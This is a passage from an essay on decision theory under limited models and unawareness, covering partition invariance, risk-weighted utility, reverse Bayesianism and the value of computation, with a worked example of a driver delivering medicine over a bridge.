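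The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built this property into the theory of his book *The Logic of Decision*. He gives a value to every proposition and does not treat states and outcomes as separate kinds of thing. The value of an act $A$ is

$$V(A)=\sum_i P(S_i\mid A)\,V(A \text{ and } S_i),$$

where the $S_i$ can be any partition. The value of "I cross and the bridge is open" is itself an average, by the same rule, of its values with and without the pharmacist. The rule thus builds in the averaging condition, and a finer division only spells out a calculation that the coarser one already contained.

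Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of a state given the act, so it counts an act as good if it is evidence of good results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists instead want the probabilities to reflect what the act would bring about. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2022, first published in 2000), Joyce argues that causal theorists still need Jeffrey's account of value, and that every reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant.

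Some causal theorists have worked with special partitions instead. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes those that the philosopher David Lewis called "rich". A partition is rich if, once we fix the act and the state, learning how results depend on acts would not change the act's value. The division into "open" and "closed" is not rich, because learning that crossing would put the medicine in a pharmacist's hands raises the value of crossing from 100 to 120. A theory that applied only to rich partitions would require the driver to include the pharmacist from the start.

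Partition invariance ensures that an agent's coarse and fine models agree when both represent the same opinions, but not that those opinions take into account everything the agent knows. If the driver read about the strike but has forgotten it, both models give 90, because the driver still puts the chance of finding the pharmacist at 0.8.

### Relying on the small world

Joyce's (1999) condition requires an agent to be justified in believing that the full model would have the same solution as the simplified one. Given partition invariance, this belief would be justified if the simplified model's utilities were the correct probability-weighted averages over the finer outcomes. But the agent can calculate these averages only if she knows the finer outcomes and their probabilities, in which case she hardly needs the simplified model.

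The driver might instead compare the simplified model with a slightly more detailed one, but she would then need a reason to rely on the more detailed one. Suppose she adds the pharmacist and is reassured to find that the verdict stays the same. The larger model is still a small world. It gives a single value to "the pharmacist is there", although that value may depend on whether the refrigerator for the medicine is working. To rely on this model in place of the full one, she would have to be justified in believing that the two would agree, which is the condition she originally had to meet for the simplified model.

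But Joyce asks only for justified belief, and people can often estimate an average without knowing its parts. An insurer can know the average cost of a claim without knowing what caused each accident. Similarly, a driver who has crossed the bridge a hundred times might know from experience that a crossing is worth about 100. That figure reflects absent pharmacists, broken refrigerators and things the driver has never thought about, in proportion to how often they happened. This seems the best way to avoid the circularity, but it works only if today is like those other days. The driver can't know that without knowing that nothing like a strike sets today apart.

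A lower limit of 60 on the average value of crossing an open bridge would also be enough. But that limit would have to hold for everything left out, and the pharmacist alone could lower the value to 20.

### When attitudes to risk depend on detail

Risk-weighted expected utility, which Lara Buchak develops in *Risk and Rationality*, is one of the theories that let a rational agent care about risk as well as about the average outcome. To apply it, we order an act's possible utilities from the worst, $u_1$, to the best, $u_n$. We start with $u_1$, which the agent is sure to get at least, and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well:

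$$REU=u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(p(\text{utility}\ge u_i)\big)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, the agent gives less weight to uncertain improvements and is therefore averse to risk.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give an example showing that this theory is not partition invariant. A gamble has three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. With $r(p)=p^2$, its value is 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. Merging the two worse outcomes replaces them with the risk-weighted value of an even gamble between 0 and 1, which is (1/2)² = 1/4. The simplified gamble then has a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, so its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9.

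The agent has the same opinions in both versions, but the verdict can change. If the alternative is a certain 1/2, the agent should take the gamble according to the detailed model and refuse it according to the simplified one. The gamble's ordinary expected utility is 1 in both models. Its risk-weighted values differ because merging the outcomes replaces a chance of getting nothing with a larger chance of getting a little, and the risk-weighted theory is designed to be sensitive to such differences. Buchak accepts that an agent must therefore apply the theory to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about.

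Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines one of the main reasons for adopting Buchak's theory. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $1 million for certain (A) to an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (B). Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million (C) to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million (D). Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because replacing B with A changes the expected utility by the same amount as replacing C with D. Buchak's theory allows it. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and $r(p)=p^2$, then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9901, while C is worth 0.02 and D is worth 0.0121.

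But those prizes are small-world outcomes. Someone who wins a million may still fall ill, lose the money or have an unexpectedly happy life. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This uncertainty is modest, since the million raises expected utility by five standard deviations. With the same $r$, B now scores higher than A, at about 0.900 to 0.887, while C still scores higher than D. The theory no longer gives the common preferences, because A is no longer free of risk.

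Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 restores the preferences if $r(p)$ is $p^{2.05}$, but the agent would then have to be certain, to more than twenty decimal places, that bad luck will not cancel out the gain from the million. At a standard deviation of 0.19, the exponent has to lie between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.2 Thoma and Weisberg found no exponent that restores the preferences. Even $p^2$ is extreme, since an agent with that function and utility proportional to money would refuse an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100.

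The result depends on their choice of bell curves, as they acknowledge by calling it one natural way to fill in the detail. A defender could also reply that agents may decide for themselves how far ahead to look and treat everything beyond that point as closed, so an agent could treat the million as certain. But this would give up the requirement to use final outcomes, and two agents with the same beliefs and tastes could reach different verdicts merely because one described the prizes more finely.

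### Restricting the theory

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, concludes that expected utility theory is the right standard only in small worlds. He compares it to Euclid's geometry, which works well locally but not everywhere. A Greek geometer who measured the angles of a triangle drawn in a field would have found that they add up to 180 degrees, but the angles of a triangle that covers a large part of the earth's surface add up to more.

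Binmore thinks that Savage's axioms describe an agent at the end of a process that the theory leaves out. Savage changed his answers to the problem above when Allais showed him that they were inconsistent. Binmore imagines an agent doing this with all her beliefs. She considers what she would think after each discovery she might make, notices conflicts, and adjusts her first impressions until they are all consistent. She can finish only if she can go through all possible discoveries in advance. In a large world, something will eventually happen whose implications she never worked out, and it may then be sensible to rethink her opinions from the beginning instead of updating them by rule. Binmore's example is the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

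Binmore says that Savage found it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. In the passage Binmore cites, Savage calls the look-before-you-leap principle preposterous when carried to extremes. Elsewhere, Savage says that taking the larger of two worlds as the model does no harm in principle. Savage objected that nobody could carry out the calculation, whereas Binmore doubts that the theory would be the right one to use.

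A restriction to small worlds helps only if agents can tell when they are in one. Binmore's *Making Decisions in Large Worlds* defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before leaping. A game of chance with fixed rules qualifies if it is simple enough. Read strictly, the definition excludes nearly every practical decision. It excludes even the driver's delivery, which has only two routes and four combinations of facts, because the driver has not considered what to think on learning of a strike, a burst tyre or a colleague's new shoes. Binmore does allow expected utility as a modelling tool, and he does not object to statisticians using starting probabilities that have worked well in similar cases. That would cover the driver who has made a hundred crossings, within the limits already described.

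### Treating the model as an argument

Shafer thinks people construct small worlds, rather than discover them as parts of the grand world, and construct their probabilities and preferences as they go. In his view, analysing a decision by expected utility means arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. That argument may or may not be convincing, and in some cases a different kind of argument is better.

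On this view, the driver's model amounts to the claim that taking the bridge is like holding a lottery ticket with a 90 per cent chance of winning 100. A passenger could object that a lottery prize does not depend on who is at work that day. The driver could answer by averaging over whether the pharmacist is at work, or could drop the comparison and reason more simply that a patient who needs the medicine should not have to depend on a strike.

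On Shafer's view, the driver no longer has to show that the model matches a grand world, which Shafer, as Drechsler quotes him, called "an outrageous fiction". An argument can be reasonable without being conclusive, as arguments in court are. But it can also fail because of a fact that nobody in the discussion remembered, and a driver travelling alone has nobody else to raise objections. Shafer's view makes it easier to say when someone is entitled to act on a model, but it does not change the chance of a wrong verdict.

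### Asking less of the agent's imagination

*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) keeps most of Savage's theory but removes some of its stranger assumptions. To give every outcome a utility, Savage needs, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu's example is a traveller who chooses a plane over a train and may find the flight cancelled. One possible outcome is arriving by plane at a certain time, and Savage's proof requires the traveller to rank an act that would produce this outcome, or one exactly as good, even if the plane never takes off. Similarly, the driver would have to rank an act that delivers the medicine over the bridge even when the bridge is closed.

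Gaifman and Liu prove that two such constant acts are enough if the agent prefers one to the other. The proof covers acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which they think is all a theory of practical choice needs. They also drop the requirement that the agent's events include every combination of infinitely many others. Savage was uneasy about that requirement but saw no way to do without it. Their agent still has unlimited powers of logic and calculation, so the theory is more realistic only in that the agent has to treat fewer impossible acts as real options.

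This makes a small world easier to set up, because the driver can assign utilities without imagining a delivery over a closed bridge. The probabilities can still be wrong. In the example of Jones and the convertible, Jones's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, including the assumption about constant acts, so they also satisfy the weaker assumptions that Gaifman and Liu put in its place. Their method would also give a dry summer a probability of 0.75.

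## What if the missing possibility has never occurred to the agent?

The driver could add the pharmacist to the model as soon as somebody mentioned pharmacists. Now suppose one span of the bridge may be damaged, and a van could get stranded halfway across with the medicine on board. The driver has never thought of this. The model lists the bridge as either "open" or "closed", and the driver sees no reason to add anything.

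This is unawareness. The forgetful driver gave the marathon too low a probability, but this driver has no probability for damage at all.

Unawareness is also more than not knowing. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid his driveway. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know about them, since they have never occurred to him.

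Some unawareness is easy to correct. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, calls unawareness radical when a person is unable in principle to imagine something, such as a flavour they have never tasted. A cook who forgets to ask how salty a dish will be has the non-radical kind, and so does the driver, who would understand at once if a passer-by mentioned the damaged span.

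### Why a single set of states is not enough

Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of states. An event is a set of states, and an agent knows that an event has occurred if it occurs in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues prove that models of this general kind allow only a trivial form of unawareness.

A Sherlock Holmes story illustrates the problem. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a dog intruder. Neither animal made a sound, so Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible: a human intruder, a dog intruder and no intruder.

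In the silent state, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he doesn't know it. (He would know that he doesn't know it only if the cat had howled, because he would then be sure that the intruder was a dog.) He therefore seems to be unaware of a human intruder. But he is aware of the silent state. He does not know in any state that the silent state has occurred, and because this is true in every state, he knows that he doesn't know it. Since the silent state is the only one in which he seems unaware of a human intruder, he is aware of the possibility that he is unaware of one, which makes no sense.

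The general proof uses three axioms about an agent who is unaware of an event:

- The agent does not know that the event has occurred, and does not know that they don't know it ("plausibility").
- The agent never knows that they are unaware of that particular event ("KU introspection").
- The agent is also unaware of being unaware of it ("AU introspection").

Write $K(E)$ for the set of states in which the agent knows $E$, $U(E)$ for the set in which the agent is unaware of $E$, $\neg$ for "not", and $\Omega$ for the set of all states. Suppose the driver is unaware of $E$, the damage to the bridge. By the third axiom, the driver is unaware of $U(E)$. The first axiom applies to $U(E)$ as it does to any other event, so the driver does not know that they don't know $U(E)$. But by the second axiom, "the driver does not know $U(E)$" is true in every state. The driver therefore fails to know something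 that is true in every state:

$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))=\neg K(\Omega).$$

The usual models don't allow for a possibility that has never occurred to the agent. Many assume that agents know whatever is true in every state, so no agent is ever unaware of anything. Many also assume that agents who know one event know every event it implies. Every event implies $\Omega$, so an agent who does not know $\Omega$ knows nothing. Under this second assumption, a driver who had never thought of a damaged span could not know what day it was.

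If we drop both assumptions, all the axioms can hold together, as Dekel and colleagues show with a three-state example. But they also show that the problem returns under a much weaker, plausible assumption: a driver who is aware of the marathon knows that either there is a marathon or there isn't. That statement is true in every state, so in the model it is the same event as $\Omega$. A driver who is unaware of the damage does not know $\Omega$, and so cannot be aware of the marathon or of anything else.

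The problem arises because the same states serve as both the modeller's and the agent's description of how the world might be. The modeller's states specify whether the span is damaged, but the driver's should leave this out. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with two kinds of state, real and subjective. The span is either damaged or not in the real state, but in the driver's subjective state "the span is damaged" is neither true nor false, which is what makes the driver unaware of it. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) develop a general model with many separate state spaces, some richer than others, and show that it satisfies the previously proposed conditions on unawareness.

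*On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) keeps the single set and instead revises the assumption that agents know whatever is true in every state. With or without the single set, the second axiom is a problem for anyone who wants to verify a model. If agents can never identify a particular event as one they are unaware of, they cannot list the events they have missed and check each one.

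### Making room for a new possibility

Suppose the passer-by does mention the damaged span. The driver then has to add a possibility. Conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, removes possibilities that the evidence has ruled out but provides no way to add one.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for such cases, which include several kinds of discovery. Columbus could not have listed a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. French doctors in Panama knew about yellow fever, but when they stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, they did not realise that the bowls were breeding the mosquitoes that carried the disease.

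Under this rule, an agent who learns of a new possibility lowers the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. For example, the driver might choose between a bet that pays if the bridge is open and one that pays if it is closed, with both called off if the van gets stranded. Hearing about the span should not change which bet the driver prefers, so it should not change how likely "open" is compared with "closed".

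Before the passer-by spoke, the driver thought the bridge nine times as likely to be open as closed. Let $d$ be the probability that taking the bridge would leave the van stranded, and suppose that this outcome is worth −400, since the patient gets no medicine and the van may be lost. By the rule, "open" now has probability 0.9(1 − *d*) and "closed" has 0.1(1 − *d*), so the expected utility of the bridge is

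$$100\times0.9(1-d)+0\times0.1(1-d)-400d=90-490d.$$

The road is still worth 50, so it is the better choice if *d* is greater than 40/490 = 4/49, or about 0.082.

| Probability of getting stranded | Open | Closed | Bridge | Road | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.099 | 85.1 | 50 | bridge |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.095 | 65.5 | 50 | bridge |
| 0.08 | 0.828 | 0.092 | 50.8 | 50 | bridge |
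| 0.10 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 41.0 | 50 | road |

The verdict depends on *d*, but the rule does not give its value. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) describes this as a key feature of Karni and Vierø's model and adds an assumption that narrows down the new probabilities.

The driver also needs a utility for being stranded. Dietrich's theory covers changes in awareness of outcomes as well as states, and has three rules for revising an agent's attitudes. First, probabilities of events that survive the change keep their proportions, as in Karni and Vierø's rule. Second, enough probabilities never change, and these represent objective risks. Third, utilities of surviving outcomes may change only by an increasing affine transformation, which means multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant.

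For example, the driver might want a new scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. Adding 400 to each utility and dividing by 5 gives 100 for crossing an open bridge, 90 for the road, 80 for finding the bridge closed and 0 for getting stranded. The bridge is then worth 98(1 − *d*) against 90 for the road, and the threshold is again 4/49. The driver could also keep the old numbers in this example, but Dietrich shows that no choice of scale makes this possible in general. His rule for utilities applies only to outcomes the agent already had, so it does not supply the −400 either.

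### When the old ratios should change

The passer-by's remark might reasonably also make the driver think the bridge is more likely to be closed, since damage is a reason to close a bridge. If the driver now thinks "open" only four times as likely as "closed", the bridge is worth 80(1 − *d*) − 400*d* = 80 − 480*d*, and the road is the better choice once *d* exceeds 0.0625. For any *d* between that figure and 0.082, the better choice depends on whether the driver keeps the old ratio.

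In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that keeping the ratios is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their cases, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests a possibility you had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary warm friendship. Similarly, when Einstein introduced physicists to special relativity, their relative confidence in existing claims about the speed of light changed.

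The party and the theory were new alternatives, but the same thing can happen when an agent only divides old possibilities more finely. Suppose you know that a cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in either French or German. It then occurs to you that the language may be easy or hard. You expect easy language because you think the owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You are now more confident that the film is a thriller, although you have learned nothing new about what the cinema is showing.

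A defender of the rule could say that you were merely correcting sloppy reasoning, since you already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but not the idea that films differ in how hard their language is. Another defence is that the change happens in two steps, where you first become aware of the new possibility and keep all the ratios, and then revise your probabilities in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing between the steps prompts the revision, so the division seems to exist only to save the rule.

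They do think the old ratio should stay the same when the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the two possibilities being compared. That restriction is sensible, but the driver has to decide whether damage to the span is relevant to closure before using the rule.

Changing the rule might also help. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise it so that a discovery can rule out states the agent used to think possible. Schipper (2025) considers an agent who is slightly unsure of their starting probabilities. The agent has several sets of probabilities and acts on the one that seems most credible. They revise every set by Karni and Vierø's rule, but the discovery may make a different set the most credible, so an observer would see the ratios change.

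### Two cases with the same numbers

Mahtani (2021) raises a different objection in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, using a pair of examples. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, so you give each a probability of 0.5. As far as you are aware, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has probability 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you give a probability of 0.2 to that person being the singer, it seems natural to reduce the landlord and Bob to 0.4 each, which raises the probability that a tenant is singing to 0.6.

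In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, the lion should fall to 0.3 and heads should stay at 0.5, because the coin is still fair. The ratio of heads to the lion should therefore change, even though the ratio of heads to tails should stay the same.

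Both cases started with the same probabilities and the same logical relations between the possibilities, so a rule based only on these cannot give the right answer in both. Karni and Vierø's rule, applied without restriction, does even worse. "Bob" and "a tenant" started with equal probabilities, and the rule would keep them equal, leaving the other tenant with a probability of zero.

In the driver's case, the calculation above is correct if a damaged bridge is a third possibility alongside an open and a closed one. But the bridge may be damaged and still open to traffic, which would make "stranded" one way for the bridge to be open, as Stonehenge is one way to land tails. All of *d* should then be subtracted from the probability of "open", so the bridge is worth 100(0.9 − *d*) − 400*d* = 90 − 500*d*, and the threshold is 0.08 instead of 0.082. The difference is tiny, and the driver would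 do better to spend time finding out about *d* than deciding between the two calculations.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating two tasks. An agent must first work out which new possibilities correspond to which old ones, and then extend the old probabilities. After the first task is done, a reformulated version of the rule can deal with both of Mahtani's examples. The agent still has to choose how to match old and new possibilities, and Roussos recommends disturbing earlier reasoning as little as possible.

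Mahtani's own explanation is that you had an attitude to the other tenant before the thought occurred to you. Suppose you hear the singer shout a complaint to the landlord on behalf of "Bob and I". You would be mildly surprised if this were your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had stayed there many times and nobody had ever mentioned a third person. A difference in your earlier dispositions explains the difference in surprise.

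This might help the driver find a value for *d*. Someone who has lived beside the river for years may find the damaged span far-fetched or plausible when they hear about it, and that reaction may reflect real knowledge. But they have the reaction only after somebody mentions the span. Mahtani also leaves aside radically new concepts, for which people may have no such dispositions.

### Suspecting that something is missing

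People who have been surprised before can expect more surprises. This is consistent with the axioms of Dekel and colleagues, which rule out only an agent knowing, of a specific event, that they are unaware of it, so Watson may well know that he has missed something.

An agent with such a suspicion can add a catch-all possibility, "none of the above". Karni and Vierø (2014) do this for outcomes in *Awareness of Unawareness*. In their example, two drugs treat the same condition, one long in use and the other newly approved after doing better in tests. Each may succeed or fail, which gives four combinations. If each may also have an effect that nobody has thought of, there are nine. The agent assigns a probability to meeting an unknown outcome and a utility to that outcome, which is low if the agent fears the unknown and high if the agent is excited by it. A patient who thinks the list of outcomes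 is complete should take the new drug, but one who fears unknown effects and thinks the new drug is more likely to have them may prefer the old one.

Karni and Vierø want every preference in their theory to correspond to a bet that somebody could settle. This excludes bets that would deliver an unknown outcome in a state where all the outcomes are familiar. Someone could still promise to deliver whatever unknown outcome turns up, if one does, and this is enough to give the unknown a utility.

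The driver valued the bridge at 88.2 by allowing a 2 per cent chance that "something else goes wrong" and giving such a trip a value of 0. If the unknown is instead as bad as being stranded, the bridge's value falls to 80.2, which is still well above the road's. The road becomes the better choice only if the unknown is worth less than −1,910. The driver has no idea what the unknown is, so it is hard to see what could justify putting its value above or below that threshold.

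If the driver makes the same allowance for both routes, the utility of the unknown cancels out and the bridge leads by 0.98 × 40 = 39.2. A catch-all can therefore change the choice only if the driver has some reason to think that unforeseen events are more likely or worse on one route than on the other.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that catch-alls belong in a model of the agent's own point of view. A catch-all such as "none of the above" means everything except the possibilities on the list, and an agent who cannot say what "everything" includes may not grasp what is left over. They concede that this worry could rule out too much, since people have opinions about plenty of things they cannot spell out. They conclude that agents may use catch-alls but that rationality does not obviously require them to, though they mention Chloé de Canson's argument that it does.

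To respond with caution instead, the driver has to know which act is the cautious one. The road avoids the river but may have hazards the driver has never thought of, and waiting for more information leaves the patient without medicine.

In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) identify conditions under which an agent with limited awareness still chooses correctly. Roughly, the possibilities the agent has not considered must be independent of those it has, and must affect utility separately from them. The damaged span fails the second condition because it harms only a driver who takes the bridge. Nobody can confirm either condition for possibilities that have never occurred to them.

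### Learning from past surprises

Steele and Stefánsson report that a later model by Grant and Quiggin (2013) bases the probability of a catch-all on the agent's past experience of limited awareness, which is ordinary induction. If something unimagined went wrong on 6 of the driver's last 200 bridge deliveries, 3 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of a surprise on the next one. The road would then be better only if surprises were worth less than about −1,240 on average, and the driver can compare that figure with how bad the six were.

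Such a record can miss the possibilities that matter most. A disaster with one chance in a thousand on each trip has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 200 trips. The record also includes only the omissions that were discovered. If a ferry had been better than both routes all along, the 200 deliveries might never have revealed it.

The rate of surprises may change too. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas discoveries such as the structure of DNA opened up new questions and could leave people feeling more ignorant. A driver who has worked in one small town for years probably has fewer surprises left after each discovery, while one who has just moved to a city may find that each discovery raises new questions.

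The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would overturn a plan rather than slightly adjust it. The damaged span is a crucial consideration for the driver if *d* is above the threshold. Finding one crucial consideration doesn't show that the new plan is right, because another may overturn that plan too. The driver who turns back from the bridge could learn that the road floods after heavy rain, and then that it has not rained for a month.

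The difficulty is greater for people who care about a wider range of effects. The driver wants to deliver one package and has 200 earlier deliveries to learn from. Someone who chooses between charities by their effects on everyone, including people born centuries from now, has no comparable record, because nobody has seen how such choices turn out. If nothing distinguished the charities, it would be reasonable to assume that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad and will cancel out, just as the driver could make the same allowance for two routes that seemed alike. But the driver knows that only one route crosses a river, and a donor will usually know of some difference between two charities that could matter in a similar way.

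## Can an agent calculate when to stop looking for relevant knowledge?

A driver who suspects that the model is missing something can search memory, phone someone or think for longer, but each of these delays the medicine. One answer is to keep looking only while the expected gain outweighs the harm from delay. I. J. Good, who proved that free information never lowers expected utility, proposed this for deliberation that is not free. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his 1971 definition of "type II" rationality: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Ordinary, "type I" rationality ignores them.

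Metareasoning is reasoning about what to reason about and how much. Some early work on it concerned games. A chess program cannot examine every line of play, so it has to choose which lines to examine and when to stop and move. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Good suggested in 1968 that a program could make these choices by estimating how much each further step of search would improve its move.

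### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, derived a formula for the value of a single step of search in a game. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain the general theory behind it. At any moment the agent has a default act $\alpha$, the one that looks best so far. It can do $\alpha$ now or first carry out a computation $S$. We can count a calculation, a search of memory or a telephone call as a computation. If the agent will act immediately after $S$, the net value of $S$ is

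$$V(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[U(\alpha_S)-U(\alpha)\big]-TC(|S|).$$

$\alpha_S$ is the act the agent would choose after computation $S$. $U$ is the utility of acting without delay, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible results of $S$. The last term is the time cost, where $|S|$ is how long the computation takes and $TC$ is what the agent loses by waiting that long. The agent should keep carrying out the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, and then do whatever act looks best.

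For the driver, a call to find out whether the bridge is open has a benefit of 95 − 90 = 5. If the delay loses 2 points, the call has a net value of 3 and the driver should make it. When the same-decision probability is 1, a computation could not change the choice, so it has no benefit and its net value is negative if it takes any time.

Subtracting a single penalty for delay assumes that delay is equally bad whichever act the agent then chooses, which is not always true. If the road takes an hour longer than the bridge route and the pharmacy closes at six, ten minutes on the telephone could make the road useless but leave the bridge route as good as before.

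The driver can also use the formula to calculate the value of searching memory, but only with an estimate of how likely the search is to succeed. If ten seconds of thought had a 20 per cent chance of settling whether the bridge is open, it would be worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. A driver who has forgotten reading about the marathon has little basis for the 20 per cent estimate. The 5-point value is also too low given everything stored in the driver's memory, because recalling the two facts would improve the choice by 50 points.

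### Pricing one question at a time

Some computations lead to further computations. Schut and Wooldridge describe a chief executive considering an unpopular policy, such as closing factories. She can first run a rough simulation, then a more detailed one if the results are unclear, so the value of the rough simulation depends partly on what she would do after it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from carrying it out and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation in the sequence.

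These sequences can be arbitrarily long, so Russell and Wefald used a shortcut called the single-step assumption, which values each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This shortcut can fail in the bridge example. Suppose the driver can make one call about the marathon and another about its route, and the delay from each call loses 1 point.

| Plan | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net value |
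|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the marathon | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ask only about the route | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ask about both in any case | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ask about the route, then about the marathon if the route crosses the bridge | 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Ask about the marathon, then about the route if there is a marathon | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Neither call could change the choice on its own, so a driver who evaluates one call at a time makes neither. The best plan is to ask about the marathon first, because the driver will need the second call only a quarter of the time. If there is a marathon, crossing is worth 60, and asking about the route raises the expected utility to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. A driver who evaluates one call at a time would then correctly value the second call at 20 points, before any deduction for making it, but this driver never makes the first call.

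Hay and colleagues prove that an agent using one-step valuation never continues when it should stop, though it may choose a different computation from the best possible policy. They also prove that the agent is right to stop if one-step valuation favours stopping both now and after every series of results that could still follow. The driver's case doesn't meet this condition, because the answer could be "yes, there is a marathon". In a larger problem, checking every series of results might take longer than the inquiry itself.

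Planning two steps ahead would be enough for the driver, but no fixed number of steps is enough in general. In the contest with 30 coins, a ticket costs 40 and wins 100 if the number of heads is even. If looking at each coin costs 0.1, looking at all 30 would cost 3 and gain the player 20 on average, because half the time it would save them from spending 40 on a losing ticket. But after seeing any 29 coins the player would still buy, so a player who plans at most 29 steps ahead sees no benefit in looking and buys the ticket at once.

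The shortcut can still work well. Russell and Wefald show that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general", yet their program for the board game Othello soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing better which ones to examine. This is good evidence for the shortcut in Othello, but not for problems like the driver's, where no single step has any value.

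### Pricing whole plans

An agent could avoid the error by comparing complete plans, each of which specifies what to ask next after every possible answer and when to stop. With two yes-or-no questions there are 9 such plans, and with five there are about 284 billion. The agent does not have to compare them individually, because it can work backwards from the possible states of its knowledge. In each state, every question is unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", so there are only 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 states for five questions, but about 206 trillion for thirty.

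Choosing the best computations can therefore be harder than the decision they are meant to help with, and Russell and Subramanian say it often is. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent studies have used greedy or approximate methods or kept to small problems. It develops methods that can handle substantially larger problems.

The agent can sometimes establish, without comparing plans, that it should stop. Hay and colleagues prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the driver's model, perfect information is worth 5 points. If each call loses the driver 1 point, the best plan uses at most five calls on average. If each call loses more than 5 points, the driver should make none.

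For some problems, Hay and colleagues also find a firm limit on how many computations the best policy uses. Suppose an agent must choose between an act with a known chance of success and one whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Success is worth 1, and the agent can simulate the uncertain act, losing 0.01 each time. The best policy never uses more than 22 simulations.

Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the known chance of success is one half and the unknown chance is either one third or two thirds, with equal probability. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each failure halves them. If each simulation uses few enough resources, the agent should continue as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. Successes and failures could keep cancelling out for any length of time, although the probability that they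 do so forever is zero.

### A model can be good enough to choose with but not to stop with

All these values depend on the model. In an earlier version of the bridge example, the driver gave crossing the open bridge a single value of 100, the correct average of 120 with a pharmacist at the far end and 20 without. This simplification did not affect the decision or the expected utility of 90, but it lowered the value of perfect information. A driver who knew whether the pharmacist was there could also take the road when the bridge was open but the pharmacist was absent. The expected utility would then be 0.72 × 120 + 0.28 × 50 = 100.4, so perfect information is worth 10.4 points, compared with 5 in the simpler model.

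Suppose a single call would tell the driver both whether the bridge is open and whether the pharmacist is there, but making it would subtract 6 points. The call is worth making, but a driver with the simpler model would conclude that no call could be worth 6 points. Joyce's condition that the simplified and full models should have the same solution is therefore not enough when an agent is choosing whether to keep looking.

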